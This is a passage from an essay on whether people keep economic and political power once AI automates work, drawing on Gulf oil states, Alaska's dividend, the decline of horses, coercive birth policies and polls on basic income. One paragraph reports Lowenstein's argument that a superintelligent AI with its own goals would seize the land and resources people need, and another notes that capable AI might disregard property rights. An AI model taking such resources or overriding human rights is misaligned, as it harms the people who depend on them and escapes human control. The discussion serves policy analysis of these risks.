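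The small Gulf monarchies complicate the argument further. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens receive generous public services and often well-paid government jobs, even though the economy doesn't need most of their labour. The economy depends on foreign labourers, but they have few rights and almost no prospect of citizenship. But there are few citizens, so supporting them costs their rulers relatively little.

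No oil state is as independent of its people as a fully automated state could be. Most of Norway's revenue still comes from people who work and spend, and even a dictator with plenty of oil needs human soldiers and officials. We can learn from oil states that unearned income doesn't always ruin a democracy, but not whether a democracy would survive if its government didn't need people for revenue, defence or administration.

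### What property depends on

Unlike a worker, a property owner can receive an income without being useful to anyone. But shares and land pay their owners only as long as courts and police enforce the owners' rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, notes that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights, but assumes in the rest of its analysis that this does not happen.

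Human governments can also reduce what people receive. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the oil dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Residents had no legal right to a fixed amount. Private shareholders have a stronger legal claim than Alaskans do, but people without shares would have to rely on a public fund and the politicians who control it.

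### Horses had owners who stopped breeding them

Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders reared fewer foals. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a conference paper on horse populations around the world, traces the decline to a lasting fall in demand from farmers, armies and manufacturers.

People decide for themselves how many children to have, and they don't decide as horse breeders did. American women now have about 1.6 children on average, below the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable without immigration. At that rate, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before. Birth rates fell to this level while employers still wanted workers, and birth rates are much higher in many poor countries where wages are low. A fall in the demand for labour might therefore not reduce births at all.

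Some governments have overridden people's choices about having children. China limited most couples to one or two children from about 1980 to 2015. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws aimed at those whom officials considered unfit to have children, many of them poor or living in public institutions. A government can therefore control people's reproduction somewhat as a breeder controls that of horses, even in a country that holds elections. Preventing this depends on legal rights and on people's ability to defend them.

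In a paper on the obsolescence of the horse for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the historian Matthew Lowenstein extends the analogy to superintelligent AI. He notes that people stayed fond of horses after machines replaced them, but not fond enough to keep using huge areas of land to feed them. He argues that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would have a similar reason to take the resources people need, even if it bore them no ill will. He thinks neither trade based on comparative advantage nor competition between several such systems would protect people, and recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

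This version of the analogy depends on who controls the land, as in the earlier example of the tenant, rather than on breeding. But in Lowenstein's scenario, AI takes the place of the horse's owner. The history of horses can show what happens to a population whose owners have better uses for its food, but not whether AI will ever have its own goals or enough power to pursue them. If people remain in control, those who lose their work would depend on other people, who have generally cared more about their fellow citizens than farmers did about horses. This concern seems to weaken with distance, though, judging by the figures for foreign aid.

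### What voters have said so far

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Support for particular remedies is weaker. When Gallup asked Americans in 2017 about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 48 percent were in favour. Of those supporters, 80 percent (about 38 percent of all respondents) wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 percent (about 22 percent of all respondents) were willing to pay more tax themselves.

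A payment to everyone was slightly less popular. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45 percent of Americans favoured a basic income of $1,000 a month for all adults and 54 percent opposed it. Two-thirds of people under 30 were in favour, but 72 percent of those aged 65 and over were against. Older people best illustrate the power of voters, but they might use that power to block a similar income for younger people, who are much less likely to vote. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

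People can oppose a basic income and still favour other kinds of public support. In the 2016 European Social Survey, support for a basic income ranged from about 34 percent in Norway to 80 percent in Lithuania. Norwegians already have generous benefits and may not want to exchange them for something untested. But in referendums, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, and about 63 percent of voters in Hamburg rejected even a trial in October 2025.

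*Position* argues that countries should tax AI before their governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. If that is right, voters have the most power to demand such a tax while employers and governments still need them.
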